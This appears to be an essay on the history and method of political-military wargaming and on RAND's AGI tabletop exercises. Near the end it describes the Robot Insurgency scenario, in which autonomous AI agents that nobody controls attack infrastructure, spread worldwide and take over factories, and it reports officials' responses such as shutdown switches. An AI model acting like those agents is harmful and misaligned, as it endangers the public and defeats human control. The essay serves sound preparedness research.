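# How AGI tabletop exercises reuse the RAND free-form political-military game

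## Where the free-form political-military game came from

An AGI tabletop exercise is a structured discussion in which people play government officials, and sometimes company executives, who face a fictional crisis over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Definitions differ, and some exercise designers deliberately leave the term open. Participants read briefings, argue, and decide what to do or recommend, without operating real forces or computer systems. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with a long history in defence, reports on its page *"Day After" AGI Games* that its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of such simulations.

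Much of the format also comes from RAND. In the mid-1950s, researchers there developed a game in which small teams played governments in conflict. It had few formal rules. Players could propose almost any action, and people rather than formulas judged the result. William Jones's *On Free-Form Gaming* (1985), a manual drawn from three decades of running and playing such games at RAND, lists the names practitioners used: "political-military gaming", after the usual subject; "crisis gaming", after the usual problem; and "seminar gaming", after the way the teams talk. Jones preferred "free-form" because organisers can easily reshape the procedure and no model dictates how a team must write down its decisions.

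Four parts of that game recur in AGI exercises: country teams, move periods, injects and a debrief.

A country team is a group of participants who act as the leadership of one government. Unlike the older game, the RAND AGI exercises reported in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) have only one team. Its members play the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on national security, and no team plays China. Other AGI exercises have separate teams for the United States, China and the leading AI developers.

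A move period, or turn, is the stretch of real time in which a team discusses its situation and decides what to do. Game time is the date inside the scenario, which advances separately from real time. In the procedure Jones describes, game time usually stops while the teams deliberate, then jumps to the next moment that calls for a decision. Smith and colleagues advance game time by about a week between the first and second turns.

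An inject is new information, or a new event, that the organisers introduce to move the scenario on. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) give an example in the *Infinite Potential* report, from a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, participants consider intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, they learn that a leading American AI company has crossed what it calls the AGI threshold and wants direct government support. The organisers of RAND's AGI exercises prepare both turns in advance, which fits the definition of an inject as a pre-scripted message in INJECT's *Glossary of terms*, a reference page for a university exercise platform. The older game depended on a control group, the people who run the game, play everyone who has no team, and decide the results of each move. They wrote each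 new problem after reading what the teams had just done.

A debrief is the discussion after play, in which hidden information comes out and the participants draw lessons. Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist who ran early games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought it was perhaps the most valuable part of the event. But in *Political Gaming* (Bloomfield, 1959), a text for the US Army War College, he warned against relying on a debrief held straight after play, because players need time to come out of their roles. RAND's AGI exercises last two hours in all, which is convenient for busy officials, but the facilitator asks participants to reassess their first responses at the end of the second turn, without the break Bloomfield thought they needed.

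### The Social Science Division's game

The political game began partly as a protest against an attempt by RAND's mathematicians in the early 1950s to extend the war game to international politics. Emery (2021) reconstructs the mathematicians' game from the archives in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*. The players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities, and fixed tables gave the consequences of their moves. The target of a hydrogen-bomb attack, for example, could lose half its capital and 30 per cent of its population. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted political experts to help set up the model and supply its data, but he did not want their intuition to influence play.

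RAND's social scientists thought this left out most of what mattered in politics. In response, Herbert Goldhamer, Hans Speier, Joseph Goldsen and Victor Hunt developed their own game, which they also called the Cold War Game. Goldhamer outlined it in a 1954 paper, and the division played it four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Goldhamer and Speier (1959) described the procedure for outside readers in a journal article, *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, after the division had worked on it for five years.

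Emery reprints the rules. A team wrote down a move, dated it and handed it to a referee. The team could include its reasons and the results it expected, and it said which other players should learn of the move. The referee then judged whether the team's government could really make that move. The team could dispute the judgment, but only feasible moves entered the record. The referee could also overrule the team on secrecy and leak all of a move, part of it, or a false version, so that the other side had to act on the kind of information governments actually get. If a line of play seemed worth exploring again, the referee could return the game to an earlier date and restart it from a different move. At the end, the participants reviewed the moves and evaluated each other's strategies.

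Adjudication, which means deciding the results of the players' moves, relied entirely on judgment in this game, so the quality of the players mattered a great deal. According to Goldhamer and Speier, all of them had spent time in the country whose government they represented and knew many members of its ruling groups. The American team could follow whatever strategy it judged best, regardless of any administration's policy, while the other teams had to do what they thought "their" governments would do. The designers wanted to test American strategies against realistic opponents.

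A separate group of players, called Nature, supplied events that no government controls. Bloomfield recalled that Nature also stirred things up when play got slow. Nature's role is the closest ancestor of the modern inject. Goldhamer's list of suitable events included famines, popular disturbances, the deaths of important people, political action by private groups, and certain technological developments. In the 1950s game, therefore, some new technology arrived as an outside event, and private organisations had no team of their own. Designers of an AGI exercise have to decide whether to treat inventions and companies the same way.

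The pace was slow because Goldhamer wanted discussion more than progress through the scenario. The first two rounds took a few days each. The third ran for four weeks in the summer of 1955, with a dozen RAND staff giving it about half their time. For the fourth, in April 1956, three senior foreign service officers joined the RAND players, and nearly everyone worked on it full time for the month. W. P. Davison of RAND wrote afterwards that participants acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility". Emergency planners' tabletop exercises are much gentler. *Types of Training and Exercises*, training material from the US disaster agency FEMA, describes them as informal and stress-free, with minimal simulation and no time pressure. RAND's AGI exercises fall between the two, with light role-play and a serious crisis, but they take only an afternoon.

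Goldhamer and Speier said the game could educate people, test strategies in advance, and suggest problems for further research. The second claim is the boldest, and Goldhamer had been more careful in 1954, when the plan was for an intellectual exercise and expressly not for a quick, effective test of cold-war strategies. Bloomfield, writing in the same year as the journal article, found the clearest successes in teaching. A few games had anticipated real events, but Bloomfield called the idea of predicting the future this way "the ultimate temerity" and thought it impossible to say anything definite about gaming as a way to compare national strategies.

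The third benefit has lasted best. Smith and colleagues want much the same from their AGI exercises. They collect the questions participants needed answered, the capabilities they wished the government had, and the plans nobody had written. This works even if the scenario never comes true, as long as the players ask the questions real officials would ask. People who know how governments work are easier to recruit for an AGI exercise than people who know how AGI would behave.

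### Schelling and the crisis variant

The version most like today's exercises starts from a single confrontation. Jones credits it to Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and worked at RAND for part of the 1950s. Jones, who had a small role in the work, dates it to the mid-1950s and gives two reasons for it.

The first was that the war games of the time included too little politics. Their control groups calculated combat results from formulas prepared beforehand, so players had to express their moves in terms the formulas could use. Players could easily express an order to advance a division this way, but not a private warning to an ally or an offer to talk that the sender half hopes the other side will refuse.

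Jones also complained that the earlier political games had not dealt with military force. This was a fair criticism of the Social Science Division's rules, though not of the designers' intentions. Goldhamer described strategy as an inseparable compound of military and political action, and the physicists Herman Kahn and Arnold Kramish advised the players in the fourth round. But the division's sixteen rules of play contain no procedure for working out a battle. Under them, the referee decides whether a government could make a move, not what its forces would then achieve. In Jones's version, the control group assesses combat as well as diplomacy, and each team receives a book of facts about the forces and other instruments it commands.

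The crisis game also simplified the staffing. A single control group did the work that the Social Science Division had split between referees and Nature, and it also played the countries that had no team. The usual number of playing teams fell to two. Jones's manual sets out the full cycle of moves. AGI exercises resemble this compact arrangement, with a crisis at the start and a new problem at each turn. The resemblance does not show that they derive from it, since Smith and colleagues name a later RAND format, the Day After exercise, as their inspiration.

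Accounts differ on who started free-form gaming. Jones writes that Schelling first developed it, starting with the crisis game. If "free-form" means few rules and human adjudication, that cannot be right, because the Social Science Division was playing such a game by February 1955 and Schelling became an adjunct fellow at RAND only in 1956. Emery's lists of participants in the first and fourth rounds include neither Schelling nor Jones. Jones was at RAND at the time but wrote from memory some thirty years later, and acknowledges that political games came earlier. Most likely, two groups at RAND worked on similar ideas within a few years of each other, and Schelling contributed the crisis game.

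Bloomfield and Emery also give different accounts of RAND's attempt to quantify political games. Bloomfield writes that RAND's experimenters tried early on to put numerical values on political and economic factors, but gave up because the results oversimplified the world. Emery found a dispute between two divisions, in which the mathematicians never conceded and moved on to computer-based games. The argument was still going in 1971, when Shubik and Brewer's *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* recorded the objection that free-form games are unscientific because nobody can replicate them.

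RAND was also not the first in the world to run such games, although Bloomfield called it the "pioneer innovator" of games about real governments. In the early 1930s, Erich von Manstein, later a general, prompted the German armed forces' academy to begin annual games that brought together officers, politicians, businessmen and the propaganda ministry. Japan's Institute for Total War Research ran games with a political element in 1941. Goldhamer and Speier cite Manstein's memoirs, so they knew of the German games. The historian Daniel Bessner, whose work Emery follows, instead traces RAND's game to the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who taught Speier at Heidelberg and believed that immersing students in political roles gave them political empathy. These origins are compatible, since Mannheim's influence may explain why Speier liked an idea that the Germans had already tried.

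The format spread from RAND largely through people who had played it. Davison took leave to teach at MIT and directed a political game there, which caught Bloomfield's attention. Paul Kecskemeti, who had helped to write the RAND rules, then assisted with Bloomfield's first large game in 1958, and *Three Experiments in Political Gaming* (1959) also records Kecskemeti's presence. MIT continued to run games for years. Emery cites a study by the political scientist Reid Pauly of 26 games played between 1958 and 1972, with diplomats, officers and civilian strategists among the players. By 1958 the State Department was considering the technique for training diplomats, because one of its officials had taken part in RAND's fourth round and returned impressed. The Pentagon had a unit for gaming by August 1961, when a government planning paper, *Berlin Decision Exercise* (1961), proposed to include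 a colonel from the Joint War Games Control Group, which was under the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The paper also listed Schelling in the group that would observe and administer the exercise, and it justified playing by the uncertainty of a crisis and the bargaining between adversaries. In 1964 the Pentagon used a series of games to examine the bombing of North Vietnam before it began.

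## The two-team crisis game step by step

Jones doubted that a "traditional" crisis game existed, because organisers changed the procedure so often, but he took one arrangement as the standard. It has a control group ("control") and two playing teams, usually called Red and Blue, one for each side in a confrontation.

The two sides need not be countries. Jones mentions games between the parties to a lawsuit, and others among industries, environmentalists and government regulators. He says organisers have also used such games to explore the legal, social and political problems of building a hazardous plant in a city. Giving an AI company its own team therefore fits the format.

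This section uses an invented game to show what happens to a move at each step. Red and Blue both claim a strait. Red's coastguard has seized a Blue freighter there, is holding the crew, and has begun stopping other merchant ships. The game's sponsor wants to know how each government would interpret the other's signals.

### From the scenario to the written move

Each team begins with a written scenario, which describes events up to the opening date, and the fact book, which covers both teams' forces. Blue's forces would include two frigates two days' sail from the strait. Jones wants the opening problem to have at least two reasonable solutions that the scenario does not state. Preferably, every solution should involve some drawback or risk. A problem with only one sensible answer wastes the players' time. The organisers often play a short version among themselves beforehand to find flaws.

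Jones wants the players to read the scenario themselves. A long oral briefing to the whole room would tell Red too much about Blue's problem, and people who have heard a briefing may not study the written scenario. The game director must still tell each team whether it represents a government's top decision-makers or a group that advises them. Jones thinks the choice makes little difference, since control normally assumes that the leaders accept the advice. *The Political Exercise* (Bloomfield, 1961) describes a game at MIT in September 1960 that used the advisory version. It concerned a revolt against a pro-Western government in an underdeveloped country. The American team began as a planning board in a distant underground site, sending recommendations to the president.

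The teams then have three to four hours to understand the situation, choose what to do and write it down. Jones thinks a team needs at least three or four people and can have up to about 15. In a team of 20 or more, some members hardly contribute. Most players should know the subject well, but if they all come from one institution, he would add to each team a newcomer who might question solutions that everyone else takes for granted.

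Teams nearly always start by asking for more information, and control supplies it only if the real government would have had it. Players also tend to complain that they would never have let things get this bad. Gamers call this "fighting the scenario", and Jones asks them to save these complaints for the critique at the end.

A finished move contains orders to the agencies the team controls, any public or private messages, and contingent instructions, which tell control what to do if a particular event occurs. Suppose Blue decides to send the frigates at once. It also asks a neutral neighbour to carry a private offer to discuss the boundary if Red frees the crew and the ship. Blue adds two contingent instructions. If Red frees the crew before the frigates arrive, the frigates are to halt 20 miles short of the strait. If Red's coastguard boards a second ship, the frigates are to go in and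 escort merchant traffic. Blue can order an escort, but control decides whether it succeeds.

Blue should also explain its reasons to control. This feels unnatural, because control plays the neutral neighbour and everyone else from whom a real government would hide its plans. Jones still pleads with teams to share their intentions, since control may otherwise carry out the move wrongly. Players also write in a hurry and may give a vital order one sentence and an afterthought several paragraphs, so a member of control sits in each team's room and listens. This observer may not join in, and has to return to the control room even to answer a question about procedure.

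### The control group's turn

Red writes its move at the same time, without knowing any of this. It orders the coastguard to free the crew on the second day as a goodwill gesture, keep the freighter, and continue stopping ships.

Control now has to combine two sets of orders into one course of events. The fact book gives the frigates' travel time. Timing the offer is harder, because the neighbour's foreign minister might pass it on within the hour or hold it while he consults his colleagues. Control decides that he holds it until the second evening, which is believable and creates the kind of muddled signal the sponsor wants to study. Red therefore frees the crew before hearing of the offer. Blue's first contingent instruction now applies, and the frigates halt 20 miles out.

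Control must then decide where to stop the clock. It can move game time forward by minutes, hours or days, but Jones warns against skipping a moment when a team might want to change course. On the second evening, a Red patrol boat orders another freighter to stop. Blue has already told control to send in the frigates if Red boards it, but Blue wrote that instruction before it knew that Red would free the crew. A careful control group therefore stops the clock while the patrol boat is still alongside, in case Blue wants to change the instruction.

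It then writes a different account of the new situation for each team, with only what that government would know. Blue reads that the crew came home two days after Blue sent its offer. To Blue, the offer seems to have worked, and Red seems to be breaking the bargain already by stopping another ship. Red reads that two frigates appeared hours after its goodwill gesture, followed by a note asking for the freighter as well. Both accounts are accurate, but each gives its team reason to think the other is acting in bad faith.

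A group discussing the same scenario around one table could hardly produce this misunderstanding, because everyone would know what everyone else intended. One player in Bloomfield's game thought no other technique could easily simulate strategies "not mutually understood". Jones describes a variant that takes less staff and time, in which the two teams meet between moves and write the new situation together. Because each team learns how the other sees things, Jones advises against this variant when misperception is part of the problem.

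Contingent instructions work less smoothly in practice than in the invented example. In *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, Averch and Lavin (1964) report on three RAND games about European crises, for which Jones designed the procedures. In the second, set in central Europe, players objected to being held to their written plans whenever control moved the calendar forward by more than a little. They said a real government would keep revising its plans as news came in. Bloomfield's players disagreed about a jump of thirty days between the third and fourth moves. Several found it useful, others thought it made the game less realistic, and another view was that the crisis needed far longer than thirty days to develop. Longer jumps let a game cover more of a crisis in the hours available but leave fewer of the decisions to the players.

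Each new pair of papers starts another cycle. The Pentagon's games produced much the same documents. The *SIGMA I-66 Final Report*, on a senior-level game of September 1966, describes a fact book published before play, one volume containing the initial scenarios, team messages and "scenario projections", and a last volume containing a transcript of the senior players' critique.

### The critique

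After the last move, everyone meets. Jones suggests that the game director summarise the moves and control's rulings in order. The leaders of Red and Blue then explain how each situation looked to them and why they acted as they did. In the invented game, Blue learns that Red freed the crew unprompted, and Red learns that an offer was on its way. The group then discusses the real problem before turning to complaints about the game's procedure.

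The director also owes the players an explanation of why control withheld information and ruled as it did. The players have spent days making hard choices with too little information, and a RAND colleague of Jones's thought "therapy" was one reason to hold the session. Bloomfield made the same observation, and worried that emotional release competed with analysis. In 1960 he waited a night before holding the session, in line with his earlier warning. Many of his players still found the three-hour session too short, and wanted each team to meet separately beforehand and read the secret messages it had missed.

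If the game is meant as research, the group has to separate what it learned about the world from what the game itself produced. For example, it has to decide whether the foreign minister's delay resembled real diplomacy or whether control just needed a complication. Jones thinks the players can judge this as well as the analyst who watched them, and that organisers should report conclusions only with the players' agreement.

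### Hours, teams and dates

A game usually has three or four cycles, each taking three to four hours for the players and another three to four for control. That adds up to between 18 and 32 hours, not counting the opening meeting and the critique. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* records a three-move Pentagon game that lasted one week in July 1965, with players from lieutenant colonel to major general and their civilian counterparts. Bloomfield fitted four moves into three days and held the critique on the fourth morning. RAND's AGI exercises last two hours, a ninth of Jones's 18-hour minimum.

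For about half of those 18 to 32 hours, the players are waiting for control. Bloomfield decided afterwards that he had not worked his players hard enough, and that with evening sessions they could have made six or seven moves instead of four. He could not add days, because his players agreed almost unanimously that people of their standing would give at most three days and part of a fourth. Preparation takes longer than play. For each of the RAND games that Averch and Lavin describe, three or four people spent two to four weeks preparing and running the game for five to twelve players.

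The waiting is one reason why Jones advises at most four playing teams. Control has to work out how every team's move affects every other team, decide what each would find out, and write a separate paper for each. The number of pairs of teams to consider rises from one with two teams to six with four and ten with five. The players sit idle while Control does this, and they start to lose interest. Advisory groups that play parts of a government count towards the four, so a game with the United States, China and two AI companies has no room for a separate team of presidential advisers.

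Jones bases this limit on experience, and it applies to a control group working by hand. Averch and Lavin had also found adding teams "unpromising" with the time and staff available. Bloomfield's first MIT game, in 1958, had ten teams, but they could deal with one another directly. This suggests that the limit is tightest when every message and result has to pass through control. Bloomfield cut the number to two for the 1960 game, then found that this was too few because the teams knew too little about what other countries were doing.

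Jones also says the scenario should be set between six months and two years ahead, so that a new problem has time to develop but the context is still familiar enough for the players' knowledge to apply. Bloomfield's game fits this range, with its crisis dated exactly one year after the opening day.

Barringer and Whaley (1965), in *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, provide some evidence for the limit. They received answers from 82 of the 148 people who had played in nine MIT games since 1958. About a fifth criticised scenarios set several years ahead in which a few critical assumptions had changed but the rest of the world stayed much the same. No scenario can spell out everything that would follow from a radical change, so players fill the gaps with assumptions about the present, often without noticing. Barringer and Whaley also record the opposite suggestion,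 that a scenario as different from the present as possible would free professionals from conventional ideas, but they preferred to change one thing and keep everything around it familiar.

The reason for the rule matters more than the dates, because an AGI scenario can open next year and still make what the players know out of date if the technology has changed the economy, the armed forces and the speed of decisions by the players' second move.

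### The control group's power

War games often settle uncertainty by chance. If the designers know how often a missile hits its target, they can draw a random number to decide whether this one does. Jones advises control not to do this in a free-form game, even when it could calculate the odds. Control should instead choose an outcome that the players will find plausible and that serves the purpose of the game, even if it isn't the most likely one. The players' choices are already difficult without dice, because they face plenty of uncertainty that nobody can calculate, such as whether a neighbour will pass on a message. An unlucky draw could also take the game away from the problem that busy people came to study.

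Control listens to the teams' debates to judge what will seem plausible, because players more readily accept a development they have already considered. Jones would generally leave out freak accidents, even though small mishaps do sometimes change history. This approach keeps officials engaged, but it favours futures that somebody in the room has already imagined, which is a serious drawback in a game about a technology that may surprise everybody.

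The rule also gives control a great deal of power, which Jones restricts. Control must carry out a team's orders as faithfully as it plausibly can. It may decide how well the frigates perform, but it may not send them somewhere Blue did not order them to go. If the teams' moves spoil a development that control had planned, control should abandon it. Players who think control is manipulating them for no good reason will stop taking the problem seriously.

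These restrictions still let control push a game towards a crisis. In the last of the three games that Averch and Lavin describe, control played a smaller country that mattered to both sides. It told Blue that this country had not answered a diplomatic note, and told Red that the country's loyalties were wavering. Red then signalled that it would yield to Blue's terms, which might have ended the crisis, so control changed the smaller country's behaviour to keep the game going. Averch and Lavin consider this legitimate, given limited resources, but admit that it made the game less realistic.

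Something similar happened at MIT, where both teams kept avoiding the military confrontation that the organisers wanted to study. Overnight, the umpires moved game time forward and presented each team with an unacceptable loss of position unless it at least considered sending forces. One umpire said afterwards that they had sped up this development rather than invented it, which may be right. But a reader who sees only that the teams came close to war could easily overestimate the players' role in getting there.

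In *Adjudication*, a 2013 paper in the *Naval War College Review*, Downes-Martin argues that adjudicators are "dominant players", not the impartial controllers that designers take them to be. He thinks common methods of adjudication become unreliable on new problems with little experience or data, such as information warfare and a regional nuclear conflict. AGI is surely another such problem. Plausibility is a workable standard for rulings when both control and the players know roughly how the world responds, but when neither does, control's ruling may be little more than its own theory of the subject.

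### Behaviour that players can roughly predict

Jones requires the behaviour of the organisations in the game to be "somewhat predictable, albeit controversially so". Experienced people may disagree about what an organisation would do, but they need enough shared knowledge to argue about it sensibly. Diplomats could argue over whether the neighbour's foreign minister would hold the message for an hour or for two days, but none would expect him to attack the frigates. If nobody had any idea what he might do, control would be inventing his actions, and the players would have no grounds for accepting or disputing the result.

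If analysts can fully define a problem and its limits, Jones recommends a computer model instead of a free-form game. The game is for problems where people know enough to propose solutions but not enough to calculate which is best.

Even a familiar opponent can be hard to play. Averch and Lavin thought their Red teams could not reproduce the values and interests of Soviet leaders. The Red players tended to answer each Blue move in kind, partly because this spared them from working out what Blue would do next. This tit-for-tat seemed more common in the games than in real crises, and it contributed to rapid escalation. Averch and Lavin suggested putting specialists on the Soviet Union in the Red team. An AI company passes Jones's test fairly well, since people who have worked in one can help to play it. An AI system that acts for itself is much harder to play, because no one has comparable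 experience and specialists may disagree about even the basics of its behaviour.

Jones similarly advises Control to present "Cuba under Castro" rather than Castro himself, because players will disagree too much about what one person would do. Players can still consider a leader's character when choosing their moves. This advice suits a foreign ministry better than a company dominated by its founder.

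### What the game does badly

Negotiation fits poorly into three or four written moves. A team's proposal reaches the other side only when the next move period begins, and the two sides may send incompatible offers at the same time. Usually, a team states the most it hopes for and the least it will accept, and control decides whether it gets them. The teams can instead take turns, which Jones calls a "ping-pong" schedule, but then half the players wait while the others deliberate, and there are still only a few exchanges. Jones found it reasonably effective to have each team brief a negotiator. The two negotiators then step out of their roles and write an account of how the talks would have ended. Afterward, they know too much to return to their teams, so they join control.

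Averch and Lavin show how weak negotiation can distort the rest of a game. Ambassadors could not talk privately, so the teams had few ways to explore what a diplomatic note meant. They tended to read a note without a military move as a sign of weakness, so they sent forces along with their messages. Teams that waited also often lost their better options, whereas real governments can wait and talk. The lack of communication probably caused some of the escalation, although Averch and Lavin think the setting mattered too, because both superpowers had so much at stake in Europe.

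A small team cannot reproduce the staff work of a large organisation, so the game is weak evidence of how long a real government would take to gather advice and act on it. Running the game clock during the debate does not help much, because the players lack the staff that real leaders would have and may make careless decisions. Adding separate groups for the agencies that advise a government helps a little. Jones recalls that players acting as military advisers gave advice close to that of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in similar real crises. The format can apparently reproduce an agency's bias more easily than its delays, which limits its use for judging whether a government could keep up with rapidly improving AI.

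For all these reasons, Jones insists that a game's findings are suggestions to check against knowledge of the real world, not predictions. A proposal that survives several games with different players deserves somewhat more confidence. But games can't be compared exactly, because returning players have learned from earlier games and new ones bring different ideas. Later researchers tried to address this weakness with controlled experiments. The MIT players surveyed by Barringer and Whaley also saw prediction as a weak point. On a scale from 0 to 6, they gave games 4.2 for discovering unexpected policy options, but only 3.4 for working out how other countries would react. Jones's worst case is a game staged to promote a bad strategy, in which control steers play towards the desired result and the strategy's supporters can then cite the game as proof.

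Jones is also wary of games with only one playing team, although they need the fewest staff and suit a problem that lies mainly on one side. Control then plays the opponent and also judges how the two sides' moves interact. Its version of the opponent may be very unlike the real one, and the players may feel unfairly disadvantaged. If the game also has only one move, players may choose differently because they will never face the results, so Jones advises organisers to spell out the future downsides and risks of each choice. In a one-team version of the strait game, control would itself decide that Red frees the crew and then stops another ship. Blue could reasonably suspect that the organisers had planned this before Blue wrote its move.

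## RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise and the Day After format

RAND's exercises on artificial general intelligence have only one playing team, despite the drawbacks that worried Jones. They use a later RAND format, the Day After exercise, which RAND had been using for about ten years by 2003. Its inventors considered a two-team game for their first study but rejected it. Smith and colleagues, who report on a scenario called Robot Insurgency, refer readers to chapter 12 of the 2003 RAND book *New Challenges, New Tools for Defense Decisionmaking* for a description of the format.

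### The Day After method

In the early 1990s, the US Air Force sponsored a RAND study of how the spread of nuclear weapons would affect American strategy after the Cold War. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes the four series of exercises central to that work. In one, central authorities lost control of the Soviet nuclear arsenal. The others concerned a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East, a nuclear attack on an American ally in Korea, and a nuclear conflict between two South Asian states. More than 200 people took part, including officials, military officers, defence analysts, journalists and people from Congress.

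The researchers wanted to know which policies these people would argue over. They decided against a literature review, because only a small part of the policy community publishes, and against interviews, which would have taken too long. A questionnaire would have suggested more precision than they could claim, since they couldn't draw a random sample and the answers would depend on the wording.

The researchers also considered a game in which one group played the United States and another a new nuclear power. Each game might have gone in a different direction, which would have made it hard to compare what the American teams wanted to do. Running the games would also have kept the researchers too busy to watch the players.

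In the Day After exercises, groups of 6 to 12 people faced the same crisis, and each group advised the president. The exercise had three steps. On "the day of", something upset the nuclear status quo, such as a hostile state brandishing a new weapon. "The day after" came later in the same crisis, once somebody had used nuclear weapons. For "the day before", the group went back to a point months or years earlier and considered what the government could do to make the crisis less likely or less damaging. Each step ended with a memo to the president.

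In *Strategic Information Warfare*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) applied the method to attacks on computer networks. Their scenario was a conflict with Iran around 2000, and they ran it six times in the first half of 1995. The three steps took half a day. Usually two or three groups worked in parallel, each with a chairman, and compared their results after every step. The groups revised a draft memo of issues and options and tried to agree on recommendations.

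This removes most of the work a control group does in Jones's game. Nobody has to combine two sets of orders or write a separate account for each side, and the players don't spend half their time waiting. A two-team game shows what happens when one American plan meets one opponent's plan. Three parallel groups instead show how differently Americans respond to the same event, but not how an opponent would then react.

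The main addition is the step back to the day before. *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009), a blog post on gaming, argues that this step is what separates the format from other crisis exercises, and compares it with the psychologist Gary Klein's "pre-mortem" technique. In a pre-mortem, people who have drafted a plan imagine that a year has passed and the plan has been a disaster, then write down why. Critics can speak freely because everyone in the room is looking for faults.

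Molander and colleagues put this step last so that participants would plan while the problems were still fresh. In June 1995, one team used it to propose a national information officer who would report to the vice president and have access to all the relevant agencies. Participants also discussed a protected core of information systems that would keep the country functioning during an attack, but they struggled to define it. The report gives a representative quotation of their consensus: "We don't know what it is, but we must have it."

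### The Infinite Potential series

RAND calls its AGI exercises Infinite Potential. By October 2025 it had run 52 of them, using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, one of the researchers. Girven counts more than 1,400 player hours, or 13 to 14 people in each two-hour session. By 2026, RAND said it had run hundreds of AGI simulations.

The published reports cover only part of this work. Predd and colleagues drew on six runs of Two Moonshots, and Smith and colleagues on four of Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten runs with 119 participants, who faced a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes RAND's use of the method in Europe.

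Smith and colleagues argue for running so many exercises because they think AGI's effects are too uncertain for the US government to handle mainly through policies made in advance. They expect policy to develop in response to crises, and they want officials to have contingency plans ready. Girven likewise describes the aim of the exercises as preparedness rather than prediction.

This view also explains the short format. Nobody knows which parts of government or society AGI would affect most, so the researchers wanted to hear from people with many backgrounds. Almost anyone can find time for a two-hour exercise that needs no preparation. Few institutions could run a game as long as Bloomfield's dozens of times a year.

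The two-hour format limits the depth of discussion. Ten people could each speak for at most 12 minutes, and 16 people for under eight, and the two expert briefings reduce that time further. Officials can say what they would want to know, but they can hardly work through how the answer would change their advice.

### Robot Insurgency in play

In Robot Insurgency, participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, and the facilitator chairs the meeting as national security adviser. Participants speak for the interests of their office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

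The first turn begins with a briefing on a huge cyberattack against the United States. It has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. The group questions the briefer, then discusses whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. Its options include military action against suspected states and shutting down digital systems.

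The second turn is set a week later. The committee learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their motives. The participants have to advise the president again and reconsider what they recommended the week before.

Smith and colleagues ran this exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and made small changes between runs to sharpen the discussion. The groups were very different.

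| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only the fourth group consisted entirely of people with government experience. Analysts filled about two-thirds of the 50 places, and nine of the 12 people in the third run were junior analysts. (Smith and colleagues imply that every group had at least a former principal, which does not match their count for the third run.) So when they report that participants "in all exercises" wanted something, they are describing agreement between experienced officials and junior researchers. That may make the finding more robust, but they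 do not report the groups' requests separately, so a reader can't tell whether the officials asked for anything the analysts missed.

The officials came from the departments responsible for defence, foreign affairs, finance and commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. The RAND team began with offices that dealt with AI policy, then added agencies whose work AGI might affect. It also invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. Presidents don't choose cabinet members for their interest in AI, so a real committee might need much longer to accept that software was acting on its own.

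### From notes to findings

A dedicated notetaker recorded each discussion under three headings: the issues on which the group's judgments depended, the capabilities it wanted, and the "playbooks", or ready-made plans, that it wished it already had. Notetakers also recorded needs that participants only implied. RAND analysts who had watched the exercise then reviewed the notes, compared the runs and compiled the lists in the report.

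The AGI series changes the most distinctive part of the Day After method, the third step, in which participants work out what the government should have done earlier. This step was standard in the 1990s, but only some of the AGI runs include it. Two of the Robot Insurgency runs did, with a discussion about fitting shutdown switches to machines. In runs without this step, RAND's analysts infer what to prepare from what the participants lacked during the crisis.

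The shortcut saves time, but an official who complains about a missing capability during a crisis may not have decided it is worth building. When participants did discuss shutdown switches in hindsight, they raised security and civil rights problems and doubted whether the government could work with so many manufacturers. Smith and colleagues also do not describe a stage where participants checked the lists, although Jones thought organisers should report conclusions only with the players' agreement.

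In the first turn, participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack. They thought a Chinese attack would be an act of war. If terrorists were responsible, they would build a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would work with China immediately to lock down networks. Since these responses were incompatible, participants in all four runs wanted a faster way to trace AI-enabled attacks. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and better protecting military communications.

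All four groups also wanted to switch off the most dangerous machines without switching off everything, but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which infrastructure was most exposed, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. In the second turn, every group wanted backups for essential systems and some way to attack the AI agents. Proposed attacks ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks through which the government would coordinate these measures.

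Two groups discussed the public's role but failed to agree on it. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous robots themselves. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck machines the country needed for its recovery.

Much of this list is thirty years old. Molander and colleagues warned in 1996 that a president who asked whether the country was under attack, and by whom, could not accept "We do not have the foggiest idea" as an answer. Their participants also wanted a protected core of infrastructure and closer cooperation with industry. The overlap suggests that many of the requests come from the cyberattack in the scenario and would have come up without any AGI. The requests could still be right, and the overlap may mean that the government never solved the problem.

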